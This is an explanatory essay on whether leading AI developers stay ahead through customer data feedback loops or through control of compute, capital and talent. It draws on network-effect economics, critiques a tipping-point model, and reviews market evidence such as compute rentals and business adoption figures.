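# Network effects or control of resources: what keeps a leading AI developer ahead

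## What are the two explanations of a developer's lead?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability anyone has reached. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), lists the five with the most computing power: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and was formed when Elon Musk's companies xAI and SpaceX merged. The leading Chinese laboratories have less computing power, but they are also frontier developers because their models compete with the best in the world.

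A company can lead this group by having the best model, the most customers or the most compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). The same company does not always lead in all three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each developer used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. A lead in model quality is shorter-lived. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that a model stays among those with the best quality for their price for only a few months, and that the number of developers with such a model rose from two to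 eight in three years.

People often call AI development a winner-take-all race, meaning that a small lead will grow until one competitor holds nearly everything. The lead might grow because the leader's customers make its product more valuable, or because the leader controls resources that its rivals need and cannot get.

### Two chains of causes

A customer feedback loop is any process in which having more customers makes a product worth more to each of them, which attracts still more customers:

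more customers → more data about use, or more tools built around the product → a product worth more to each customer → still more customers

A product has a network effect when its users make it more valuable to one another. The telephone is the textbook example, because each new subscriber gives every other subscriber one more person to call. AI assistants do not work quite like that, since hardly anyone uses Claude or ChatGPT to reach its other users. The usual argument for a feedback loop in AI is based on data-enabled learning, in which the developer learns from customers' questions and corrections where the model fails and uses them to train a better one.

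A resource advantage is a lead that rests on holding more compute, capital, energy or skilled staff than rivals can obtain:

more compute, money and skilled staff than rivals can obtain → more experiments and larger training runs → a better model

This chain is not a loop. It lasts only as long as the shortage does, because a developer gains no lasting lead from chips that any rival can order. At present there is a shortage. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises a working paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, puts the growth of compute in frontier models at 4.1 times a year over 15 years. It also argues that early leaders have secured much of the scarce compute, data and talent.

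A developer can control compute without owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, with Google the largest owner. A developer's resource advantage may therefore be a contract to use another company's chips.

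### Moving the customers, then the data centers

Suppose every customer of the leading developer switched overnight to its closest rival, while the leader kept its data centers, staff and cash. The two explanations imply different answers about which company would be ahead two years later.

Suppose all of a leading developer's customers switched to a rival. If customers had kept the leader ahead, the rival would take the lead, because it would receive all their questions and corrections, and outside programmers would build their tools around its model. If resources had kept the leader ahead, it would still have the better model and would start winning its customers back. It might even gain for a while, because it could use the compute that had served those customers for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users,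 so a company in that position would have about twice as much for research.

In the reverse case, the customers stay with the leader and the data centers go to the rival. If the customer explanation is right, the leader should stay ahead, because it keeps getting customer data to train each new model. If the resource explanation is right, the rival will train better models within a generation or two, and the customers will switch to it.

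The comparison is fair only under three conditions. First, each company's income has to stay where it was, for example because a donor maintains it. Otherwise, a developer that lost its customers might soon lose its data centers too, because it could not pay for them. This link between the two explanations is the reinvestment loop, in which income from a lead buys the compute that extends the lead. Second, when the data centers move, the leader has to keep enough chips to answer its customers' requests, or it would fail on the first day however good its model was. Third, the leader must not rent back the data centers it lost.

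The outcome may not favor only one explanation. If either move alone makes the leader fall behind, it needed both its customers and its compute. If it stays ahead after both, it probably owed its position to its staff and their unpublished methods, which neither move affected. Skilled staff are a resource, so this would support the resource explanation, but not the version about chips.

Nobody can run this experiment, but an event in May 2026 partly resembled it. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to grow about tenfold in the year and was on course for about eightyfold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Paying customers ran into message caps and slowdowns at busy hours. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*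 explains that the strain arises because a developer trains a model once but needs compute around the clock to serve it, and more with every new user. SpaceX had built a data center in Memphis, Colossus 1, mainly for Grok. Anthropic rented all of it, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* reported.

So the compute moved to the developer that had the customers. Anthropic pays SpaceX 1.25 billion dollars a month until May 2029, after a lower initial rate, and can leave on three months' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news item on what Reuters read in the two companies' stock-market filings. A developer can thus acquire a large block of compute in weeks and give it up in three months, so compute looks like a weaker barrier to rivals than the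 word "control" suggests.

The case shows no more than that. SpaceX had compute to spare. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled with transmission delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centers. Musk said that the newer Colossus 2 was training the next Grok. According to 凤凰网, the agreement also covers compute at Colossus 2, but SpaceX described it in its filing as a way to earn money from idle capacity. The deal also provides no evidence on whether Anthropic's customers make its models better. Those customers plainly gave Anthropic a reason to rent compute and the money to do so, and the thought experiment has to remove this link between customers and compute.

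### Borderline cases

Some advantages of having many customers are not part of the customer feedback loop. The most important is economies of scale. If a model costs $500 million to develop, the development cost per customer is $50 with 10 million customers and $5 with 100 million. The larger developer can charge less or keep the difference, but customers still get the same model.

Economies of scale also create a loop, since a lower price attracts customers, who lower the cost per customer again. However, this loop changes the price and not the product. A rival with a rich parent company can match the price by accepting losses for a few years, but doing so does not by itself supply the usage data that a customer feedback loop would have given the leader. Economies of scale therefore belong on the resource side, because they give the leader more money.

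Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or stored information by moving to a rival. They keep customers without improving the product. In the thought experiment, the overnight transfer skips these costs, which afterwards protect the rival just as they had protected the leader. They slow every change of position, whatever its cause, so they can prolong a lead they did not create. An assistant that has learned a user's habits is both better for that user and harder to leave. But it is no better for anyone else, so this does not make the product more attractive to newcomers.

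A company that already runs a phone system or a search engine can put its own assistant in front of that product's users. The OECD counts default positioning and bundling among the risks to competition in AI applications. This kind of distribution is a resource, although it looks like an advantage in customers. The company acquired it in another market, and if the assistant lost all its users, the phone would still open it by default. A rival with a better model may find distribution harder to obtain than chips.

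### How the explanations get merged

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its section on market concentration says that market leaders benefit from "self-reinforcing dynamics that reward winners" and gives two examples. Economies of scale let bigger companies spread one-off development costs over more customers. Network effects let them train future models on data from users of older ones.

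Both claims are plausible, but one is about cost and the other about quality. The team used "network effect" to mean data-enabled learning, in which other users matter only through the data they generate. The discussion of economies of scale also includes the claim that larger models, which take more compute, tend to perform better. That is purely a resource advantage, and it would hold for a developer with no customers. The section does not estimate how large any of these effects is, so a regulator could not tell from it whether to open up access to user data or to chips.

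A year later, Bengio's team dropped the section from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has a narrower scope. Its chapter on systemic risks covers only the labor market and human autonomy. On resources and dependence, the report still states that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that applications in health care, finance and education rely on a small number of models.

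Other writers merge the explanations less completely. INET's summary warns of a winner-take-all outcome driven by scale, scarce inputs, data loops, switching costs and AI-driven research, but acknowledges that network effects are weaker in AI than in social media. The OECD puts data feedback loops, network effects, lock-in and self-improving models into one sentence on first-mover advantage, but also includes a table that sorts the risks by industry layer, from chips to applications. The economist Tobias Sytsma separates the explanations most clearly. His RAND study of two competing economies, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), distinguishes a deployment flywheel, in which use of AI generates learning that improves it, from a reinvestment loop, in which the gains from AI pay for more hardware. In his model, either can contribute to a lead that keeps widening.

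### Why the cause matters for catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an AI project's lead in technology and other areas that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma). Whether a single project could get that far depends on the gap between it and the next one. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises Bostrom's reasoning that the gap widens when AI ability rises faster and narrows as ideas spread. Past technological projects typically led by a few months to a few years.

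Grace printed a reply by the researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate with them. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown since 2014, and Anthropic alone was spending close to 40 billion dollars a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. By Christiano's arithmetic, a company with that budget would need a rise of roughly 250-fold, which is still enormous but far smaller.

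There is no agreement on how large the gap must be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI ability rises very fast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even very advanced AI may not give a decisive advantage over competitors whose systems are only slightly behind. On either view, the advantage depends on the gap in ability, which market share measures poorly. A company could hold nearly all the customers with a model only a little better than its rivals', or have few customers and a far stronger model that it has not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies already use internal systems more capable than those they sell.

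The cause of a lead also affects how many developers keep competing. If customers' use improves the product enough, the field may shrink to one company, and each developer has reason to release early and gather users before the others do. If the lead depends on compute and money, several rich companies can keep competing for years. Bengio's team observed in 2026 that a developer that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A single dominant developer would face less of that pressure, but its mistakes would affect everyone who relied on its model, and nobody else could correct them.

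## When do more customers make a product better for each customer?

Customers keep a developer ahead only if each new customer improves the product for the others, even when the developer already has millions. Economists began to study this condition closely in the 1980s, with telephones and computers in mind, and later applied it to products that learn from data.

### Networks and expectations

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes a direct and an indirect network effect. Telephones have the direct effect, since each new subscriber gives the others one more person to call. The indirect effect works through other products. A buyer of a personal computer benefits from strangers owning the same machine only because software companies write more programs for machines that many people own.

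The size of the network depends on compatibility. A stereo record plays on any maker's record player, so all stereo owners belong to one network. Quadraphonic records played only on players built for the same format, so each format had its own network. Similarly, a programming tool that works only with Claude strengthens Anthropic, while a tool that works with every leading model gives no developer an edge.

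In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that customer with no other users, and v(y) is the value added by a network the customer expects to have y members. Customers choose before they know how large each network will be, and the model requires only that their expectations turn out to be right.

That requirement leaves more than one possible outcome. A single seller can hold the whole market if v(A) ≥ A, where A is the most that anyone would pay, above the cost of production, for a product with no other users. Roughly, the network must be worth at least as much as the product alone is worth to the buyer who values it most. Whenever this condition holds, the market can also settle with two equal sellers, or with more than two sellers. Costs and technology are the same in every case. If customers expect one seller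 to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate as a result.

### Lock-in by chance

An accident may be enough to start expectations. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them prefer technology A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. At first everyone follows their own taste. Eventually a run of customers with the same taste will put one technology more than 10 adopters ahead, and it is equally likely to be A or B. If it is A, every later customer chooses A, including those who prefer B.

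Arthur concluded that the better technology may not win, that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. Foresight can help the leader win sooner. A customer who prefers B but sees A ahead by six adopters, and expects the lead to reach eleven, may join A at once.

The market in this example locks in to one technology only because further adoption keeps adding value. If adopters could add no more than 8 points in total, no lead could overcome a preference worth 10, and both technologies would survive.

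Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that economists had applied the idea of network externalities too widely, since ownership and contracts can resolve many of the supposed market failures. If a technology has an owner, the owner can pay people to adopt it early instead of relying on luck to attract customers. AI models have owners, so a theory of lock-in for AI has to include the models' prices.

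### Products that learn from their customers

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) model competition between companies that improve their products with customer data. In the working version (Hagiu and Wright, 2020), an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period. A product's value is its basic quality plus a learned part, which grows with the number of periods in which the company has had the customers but eventually stops growing.

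To find the winner, suppose that each company kept all the customers from now on, and take the average of its learned quality over the future, with later periods counting for less:

L = (1 − δ) × [f(now) + δ·f(next period) + δ²·f(the period after) + …]

The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when companies are patient. The company with the higher sum of basic quality and L wins every period.

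So the company with more data today can lose. Suppose learning is worth at most 10 points and the incumbent has all 10. The entrant's basic product is 2 points better, but it has learned nothing, so its product today is 8 points worse. One period with customers would teach it everything. With δ = 0.9, the entrant's total is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 against the incumbent's 10, and it wins. It sells 8 points below cost for one period and then earns 2 points in every later period. With δ = 0.7, its total is 9 and the incumbent keeps the market.

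Hagiu and Wright prove that, in this basic model, the company that creates the most value over time wins. This result requires that the entrant be free to cut its price. If both products have to be free, customers compare their current quality, 10 against 2, and the incumbent wins for good. Many people use AI assistants without paying, so a challenger can't win those users by cutting its price. It could still offer them a more expensive AI model or higher usage limits, but it would need enough money to cover the loss. Hagiu and Wright's model doesn't limit how much the entrant can spend. A challenger may therefore need more resources than the incumbent to overcome a disadvantage in data.

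The theory distinguishes learning pooled across users from learning about one user. Google Maps uses each driver's position to improve the traffic forecast for all drivers, while a Nest thermostat learns mostly about its own household. For the same learning curve, the same company wins in both cases, but it earns more when learning is pooled. A customer whose product adapts to them knows that leaving will become harder, so they demand a lower price up front. With pooled learning, no single customer's choice changes the later competitive balance between the companies, so customers don't demand that discount.

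### When learning is a network effect

Pooled learning makes a product better because other people have used it, which is a network effect in a loose sense. A stricter test is whether a customer has to guess what other customers will do. A telephone buyer has to, but a Google Maps user who can switch freely doesn't, because they can use whichever product is better today and switch next month if most other users have moved to another one.

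Hagiu and Wright found that customers have to guess which product others will choose if the product improves while they are still using what they bought, or if they pay once and keep it for years. Even when products are free, customers have to guess if a product learns both from all its customers and from each one individually. They then want to start early with the product that other customers will improve, because switching later means losing everything their first product has learned about them.

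When customers have to guess which company will win, an incumbent can survive merely because everyone expects it to. In the paper's model, when two free products both start without data, the company that customers expect to win can still win with a worse product. Its product can be worse by up to δ times either the value of pooled learning or the discounted value of personal learning, whichever is smaller. An AI assistant that trains on everyone's conversations but remembers little about each user would therefore gain little from being expected to win, however much the pooled data improved it.

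Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue in *Data-enabled learning* that people understand why a games console needs many players but rarely see how a product learns from data, so they tend to compare products as they are now. This makes it easier for new competitors to enter the market. A challenger can also buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas a telephone company without subscribers can only recruit them.

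Learning from data also takes continuing work. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, contrasts this with Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that had revenues of about 660 million dollars in 2021 with 50 employees. Buyers and sellers use the site to reach each other, and neither group needs Craigslist to improve anything. An AI developer has to collect, clean and secure its data, and often has to pay people to judge the model's answers.

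### Why saturation decides whether the leader pulls away

How far a lead in customers turns into a lead in quality depends on the shape of the learning curve. A simple curve with diminishing returns is

q(n) = b(1 − e^(−n/N))

where n is the number of customers, b is the most that learning can ever add, and N sets how quickly the curve flattens. A company with N customers has 63 percent of the possible benefit, and one with 3N has 95 percent. The table compares a leader that has 80 million customers with a rival that has 20 million. In the last column, every million customers add the same amount, c, as in an idealised network effect.

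| | N = 10 million | N = 100 million | Linear network effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, 20 million customers | 0.86b | 0.18b | 20c |
| Leader, 80 million customers | 1.00b | 0.55b | 80c |
| Gap | 0.14b | 0.37b | 60c |
| Gap after both double | 0.02b | 0.47b | 120c |
| Gap after both double again | 0.0003b | 0.41b | 240c |

When N is 10 million, the leader has learned practically everything, and its extra 60 million customers are worth 0.14b. Adding more customers would barely widen the gap. The rival can still narrow it, because its next million customers teach it about 400 times as much as the leader's next million teach the leader. When N is 100 million, that ratio is less than two to one and the gap is still growing. But as long as the leader has four times as many customers as the rival, the gap peaks at 0.47b, when the rival has about 46 million customers, and then shrinks. Under the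 linear effect, all 60 million extra customers keep adding to the leader's advantage, and the gap doubles whenever the market does.

A quality gap produces a winner-take-all market only if it attracts enough customers to sustain itself. Suppose two companies have 50 million customers each, and one million people switch by chance. The resulting quality gap is 0.0013b if N is 10 million and 0.012b if N is 100 million. The market tips only if this gap would attract enough customers to make the split more uneven than 51 to 49. Customers therefore have to be nine times as sensitive to quality for the same switch to tip the faster-saturating market, where N is 10 million. If such a market tips at all, it probably does so early, while both companies are small.

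Ordinary network effects also weaken with scale. Katz and Shapiro assume that v(y), the value each customer gets from a network of size y, flattens as the network grows, and few people value their telephone more because a stranger on another continent has bought one. Data effects and ordinary network effects therefore differ in degree, but Hagiu and Wright expect ordinary network effects to last much longer.

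Data from more customers can keep making a product more valuable to each of them even after its technical accuracy has nearly stopped rising. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright contrast thermostats, which soon learn a household's habits, with driver-assistance systems. A driver-assistance system might reach 90 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data and need far more to reach 99.99 percent, but the last few points determine whether it is safe to use. The same could be true of an AI agent that works unsupervised, where rare failures do the most damage.

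Old data can lose its relevance, in which case n should count only recent customers and a long history gives no protection. Rivals can also copy a visible improvement without having the data behind it. Some products need a minimum amount of data before they start to improve. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a technical advance that brings both companies closer to that minimum helps the company with more data. Once both are past the minimum, an advance that brings them closer to the end of the learning curve helps the company with less data.

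Nobody can derive N for an AI model from the theory. It has to be estimated from evidence, including market evidence on AI products.

### The case for a tipping point

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that AI markets tip. In their model, several developers sell access to models and improve them with data from use. They define flywheel intensity as η/μ, where η is the rate at which a developer turns use into training data and μ is the rate at which that data goes out of date. They conclude that above a critical intensity, about 1.5 in their simulations, any small lead grows until one developer has the whole market.

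The assumptions favor that outcome. Under them, effective data comes only from a developer's own customers, so a laggard cannot buy data, use public collections or train on a rival's answers. Learning also never levels off, although it does in the table. In the formula for the threshold, one percent more data always raises the growth of capability by 0.85 percent, whereas on the curve with N at 10 million, one percent more customers would raise the leader's learned quality by only 0.003 percent.

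Zhang and Zhang's condition for monopoly, with m developers, is

[ηQ/(μD)] × θ(1 − 1/m) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

Q is the use of a developer's model and D is its stock of data. The second factor measures how strongly customers respond to a better model, and the third measures how much data contributes to making a model better. On the right, δ₂ is the rate at which a model loses value when it falls behind. The authors treat this loss as the force that restores balance.

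The condition does not support the threshold. The proof assumes a steady state in which new data replaces old data, so that ηQ = μD. The first factor is then always 1, and the flywheel intensity drops out. This happens because if every developer extracts data twice as efficiently, they all have twice as much and their relative positions stay the same. With the paper's own values (θ = 2.5, m = 4, γ = 1.3, α = 0.35), the left side is 1.58 and δ₂ is 0.6, so the market should tip at any intensity. Reading the first factor as η/μ instead gives a threshold of 0.38. Neither reading gives 1.5, and both make the paper's baseline market unstable, although the authors describe it as stable.

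The restoring force is also doubtful. Elsewhere, δ₂ makes laggards' models lose value faster, a result the paper calls a "death spiral". This widens the gap between developers, so δ₂ belongs on the other side of the inequality.

The authors also did not measure the flywheel intensity of any real developer. They set it at 1.2 to start below the threshold. At that setting, one simulated developer raised its research spending by half and took nearly the whole market within five years. In another run, a developer with a quarter of the market stopped its research and lost almost all its customers within three years, despite the data it had collected. Both results fit the resource explanation better than the customer explanation.

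The general argument still holds despite these problems. A market of equals will tip if a small lead, like the one created when a million customers switched by chance, attracts customers faster than other forces help laggards catch up. But the paper gives no usable estimate of the point at which this happens, or of whether AI developers are near it.

### Learning that stays with the deployer

Zhang and Zhang assume that the developer learns from customers. But many people use AI through a product that another company has built on a developer's model. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), call such a company a deployer and give the example of Cursor, a programming tool that combines models from several developers. As people use the product, the deployer learns where the model fails and how to adapt it, which lowers the cost of adapting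 the same family of models next time.

Their analysis holds the quality of the underlying AI model fixed, so the flywheel cannot make it better for anyone else. The developer instead gains a switching cost, because the deployer's experience is worth less with a rival's model. The developer must also decide how open to be, because documentation, tools and published model weights help the deployer now but may make it easier to move to a rival later.

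When learning is weak, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave when a rival appears. When learning is stronger, the deployer is worth keeping, so the developer makes the model less open but still charges a high fee. When learning is very strong, the developer cuts the fee to encourage use and can make the model more open again, because the deployer's experience is enough to keep the deployer from leaving.

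In that last case, a rule that requires full openness can leave society worse off. The rule makes the rival's model so easy to adopt that the developer stops trying to keep the deployer and raises its fee, and adaptation can then fall. Xu and colleagues also examined the case where a deployer can take its experience to another model. The developer then finds it harder to keep the deployer, and this harm can disappear. A deployer that already works with several developers' models is probably closer to that situation.

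### Forced data sharing, portability and privacy

If customer data does protect a leader, an obvious remedy is to make the leader share it. Sharing data resembles compatibility in Katz and Shapiro's model. When every product in the model works with every other, all customers form one network, and the only outcome is a market of equal sellers. Katz and Shapiro also found that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society.

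Sharing data has a drawback that compatibility lacks, because an entrant that expects free data later has less reason to spend money to win customers now. That can hurt customers, because in Hagiu and Wright's basic model they receive only as much value as the losing company could have offered them, and the winner keeps the rest.

The earlier example shows both effects. The incumbent has 10 points of learning, while the entrant has none but has a basic product that is 2 points better. With δ = 0.9 and no sharing, the entrant sells below cost to win, and customers get 10 points of value from the first period on. Suppose instead that a law gives the entrant the incumbent's data after one period. The entrant no longer needs to win customers to get the data, so it stops subsidizing them and offers only its 2 points. The incumbent can win that period by offering slightly more than that. Customers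 lose 8 points in that period and gain nothing later, since they would have had 10 anyway. Total welfare rises because customers use the better product in the first period, but the two companies collect all the gain.

If the entrant's basic product is instead 1 point worse than the incumbent's, sharing helps customers a great deal. The incumbent would otherwise win every period against a weak rival. Sharing makes that rival 10 points stronger after the first period, and the incumbent has to pass those 10 points on to its customers. So forced sharing helps customers most when the entrant had little chance of winning by itself, and it can hurt them when the entrant was already about to compete hard. It hurts them in a wider range of cases when products learn about individual users.

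Data portability is a narrower remedy that lets customers take their own data when they leave. It makes it easier for them to leave a product that has learned from their use, without giving rivals all of the leader's customer data. Hagiu points to companies whose customized version of ChatGPT improves as their employees use it. It is unclear what such a company should be able to take to Anthropic, because the activity logs contain both the company's questions and OpenAI's answers.

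Privacy rules can unintentionally help the leader. If a rule lets customers withhold their data, every company learns more slowly from new customers, which most harms a company that still has much to learn. Hagiu and Wright give the extreme case of an incumbent that has already learned everything it can. The rule does not hurt that incumbent, but the entrant catches up more slowly and puts less pressure on the incumbent's prices. A rule that bound only the incumbent could have the opposite effect.

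## Do AI developers' customers in fact keep them ahead?

Customers could help an AI developer in four ways. The developer can train its next model on their conversations, or on records of its agents succeeding and failing at tasks. Its product can store a memory of each user, and other companies can build tools around its model. Conversations and agent records may improve the model for everyone, while a stored memory mostly makes one user reluctant to leave.

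### Conversations

OpenAI has a very large supply of conversations in which users correct an answer or give up. But in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that OpenAI's larger user base gives it much of an advantage in data, because most people use ChatGPT lightly. He put its audience at 800 to 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Only 5 percent of them paid, and 80 percent had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day.

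Light use by many people still produces a lot of data, though. If 800 million people each sent 100 messages a year, OpenAI would collect 80 billion, and a rival with a tenth of the users would collect 8 billion. The extra 72 billion would help OpenAI only if it learned something new from them. They would probably add very little for common requests, but they could help with rare ones, such as questions in a language that few people write.

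AI companies also generally do not train models on business customers' data, according to *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). A company that gives Claude to 10,000 employees therefore brings Anthropic money but usually no training data. This matters a great deal for Anthropic, which gets only about 20 percent of its revenue from consumers, compared with about 60 percent for OpenAI at the start of 2026.

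Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, doesn't require customers because it uses mostly public text, which any developer can collect. Grogan (2026) concludes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a data advantage, if one exists, comes from the data a company gathers while its AI does particular jobs.

### Records of agents at work

An AI agent carries out tasks that take many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. The record of its work contains each step and often the result, for example whether the program then passed its tests and whether the programmer kept the change. Few conversations end with such a clear result, so a developer can probably learn more from an agent's record than from a chat of the same length.

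The supply of these records is growing fast. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published a report on business spending, *2026* (2026). It covers traffic on OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to hundreds of models. Agents account for 80 percent of the tokens there, the word fragments in which developers measure use. Agent traffic overtook human traffic in February 2026 and has since grown 37-fold, while human traffic has grown fivefold.

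However, the company that runs the agent, which may not be the one that made the model, may keep the records and use them to train its own model. The investor Tunguz describes in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* how Cursor, a programming tool, trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 further and made it into its own product. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, did something similar with Kimi 2.6. Its model fully completed 15 of 100 legal tasks, up from 11 before the training, while Anthropic's Opus completed 14. A difference of one task is too small to show which model is better, but running the tasks cost $954 with Opus and $84 with Harvey's model. Cursor and Harvey kept the improvements for themselves, whatever data they used.

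Developers have responded by selling agents directly. According to Menlo Ventures, businesses' spending on the leading developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The developers' share of the market therefore rose from less than a quarter to about 70 percent. They can now see much more of how their agents fail, even where they aren't allowed to train on a customer's code. If a customer feedback loop is forming anywhere in AI, it is most likely in coding agents.

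### Practice without customers

A developer can also produce agent records without customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. For example, the developer might copy a software project, add a bug and write tests that check whether it has been fixed. The model can then practice on it as often as the developer's compute allows. Producing records this way requires engineers to build the practice environments and chips to run them.

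The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides some evidence that a company can catch up without many customers. In January 2025 it released R1, which matched or exceeded the reasoning of OpenAI's o1, according to Grogan. DeepSeek then had a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so its own customers can't have contributed much to R1, though rivals' models may have contributed something.

Practice environments work best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Customer data is therefore probably least necessary in coding, the largest market for AI applications, at 34 billion of 77.3 billion dollars in Menlo Ventures' figures. Practice environments are less useful for advice, where only the user finds out whether it helped, perhaps weeks later. Customers also show a developer which tasks people want done. A developer can buy some of this information. Evans points out that it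 can buy specialised data, such as spreadsheets from inside banks, or pay people to create it, but that the other large developers can do the same.

### Memory

An assistant with memory stores facts about a user, such as their job, their projects and how they like their answers. Evans calls this "stickiness, not a network effect". Memory matters little to someone who opens the app once a week, but it could keep heavy users from leaving, and they are also the most likely to pay.

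There is some indirect evidence that customers lose something by switching to another developer. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations from February 2026. People who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even when Anthropic compared similar tasks, models and countries. Some of that success may come from habits that suit Claude in particular. But some surely comes from general skill with AI, which users can take to ChatGPT, and people who kept failing may have given up before six months.

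*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed active users of AI assistants in late 2025. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor. The paper attributes this difference to habit, but it could also reflect who was in the smaller group, those who came from a competitor, since most of the switching in the sample was away from ChatGPT.

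Consumer spending is better evidence, and it suggests that customers are only weakly attached to their AI provider. Egan and colleagues studied card payments by 174 million US consumers up to April 2026. Of those who paid for an AI service, only 20 to 45 percent were still paying the same provider a year later, a smaller share than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose when developers released major new models. However, some people who cancel may remain users, because someone who stops paying OpenAI can still use the free version of ChatGPT.

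### Tools built around one model

*The A.I. boom is following a familiar script*, a note by the economic consultancy Fideres, describes how businesses could become locked in to a single model, as each workflow, skill and agent they build around it makes it harder to switch. A bank that has spent a year testing Claude on its loan files would have to repeat much of that work with GPT.

Venture investors at Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 large companies and found signs that customers do keep AI developers ahead. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report that many of OpenAI's customers still run older models because those work well enough, and that switching costs are rising. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in OpenAI keeping its customers.

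Even where customers find it hard to switch developers, the reason is mostly not a network effect, because a workflow that a bank builds for itself doesn't benefit OpenAI's other customers. Windows had an indirect network effect, like the personal computers in Katz and Shapiro's theory. Evans argues that AI models lack this effect because the user of an app seldom knows which model it runs on. OpenAI would like people to connect their apps through a ChatGPT account, which would create a network effect, but Evans doubts that the apps' owners will readily hand over their customers. If Google offers a competing standard, the owners can support both and have AI write the extra code.

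Other companies are making it easier to switch between AI models. A router is a service that connects a business to many models and chooses one for each request. Ramp (2026), which provides corporate cards and bill payment, launched one in August 2026 that covers OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and several open models. A business that uses a router can change models without rewriting its software, although it still has to check that the new model does the job. Contracts don't seem to hold many customers either. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the company's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports that businesses say their deals with OpenAI and Anthropic are not very restrictive and that customers have the stronger bargaining position.

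### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI among businesses

Ramp also publishes the best-known data on which developers US businesses pay. In January 2025, 4.1 percent of the businesses in its data paid Anthropic, according to a column in the Mexican newspaper Ovaciones (2026). Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reported that by March 2026, 30.6 percent paid Anthropic and 35.2 percent paid OpenAI. A month later, Anthropic led OpenAI by 34.4 to 32.3 percent, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026).

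Ramp then changed its method, so its later figures aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reported the first results under the new method, 41.0 percent for Anthropic and 39.5 percent for OpenAI. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) put the two at 44.8 and 40.6 percent in October 2026, and SpaceXAI at 6.3 percent, up 2.2 points in one month.

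OpenAI started with far more business customers than Anthropic, and with hundreds of millions of consumers whose conversations it could learn from. Anthropic still caught up in 15 months. If a strong customer feedback loop had operated across the whole market, Anthropic should have fallen further behind.

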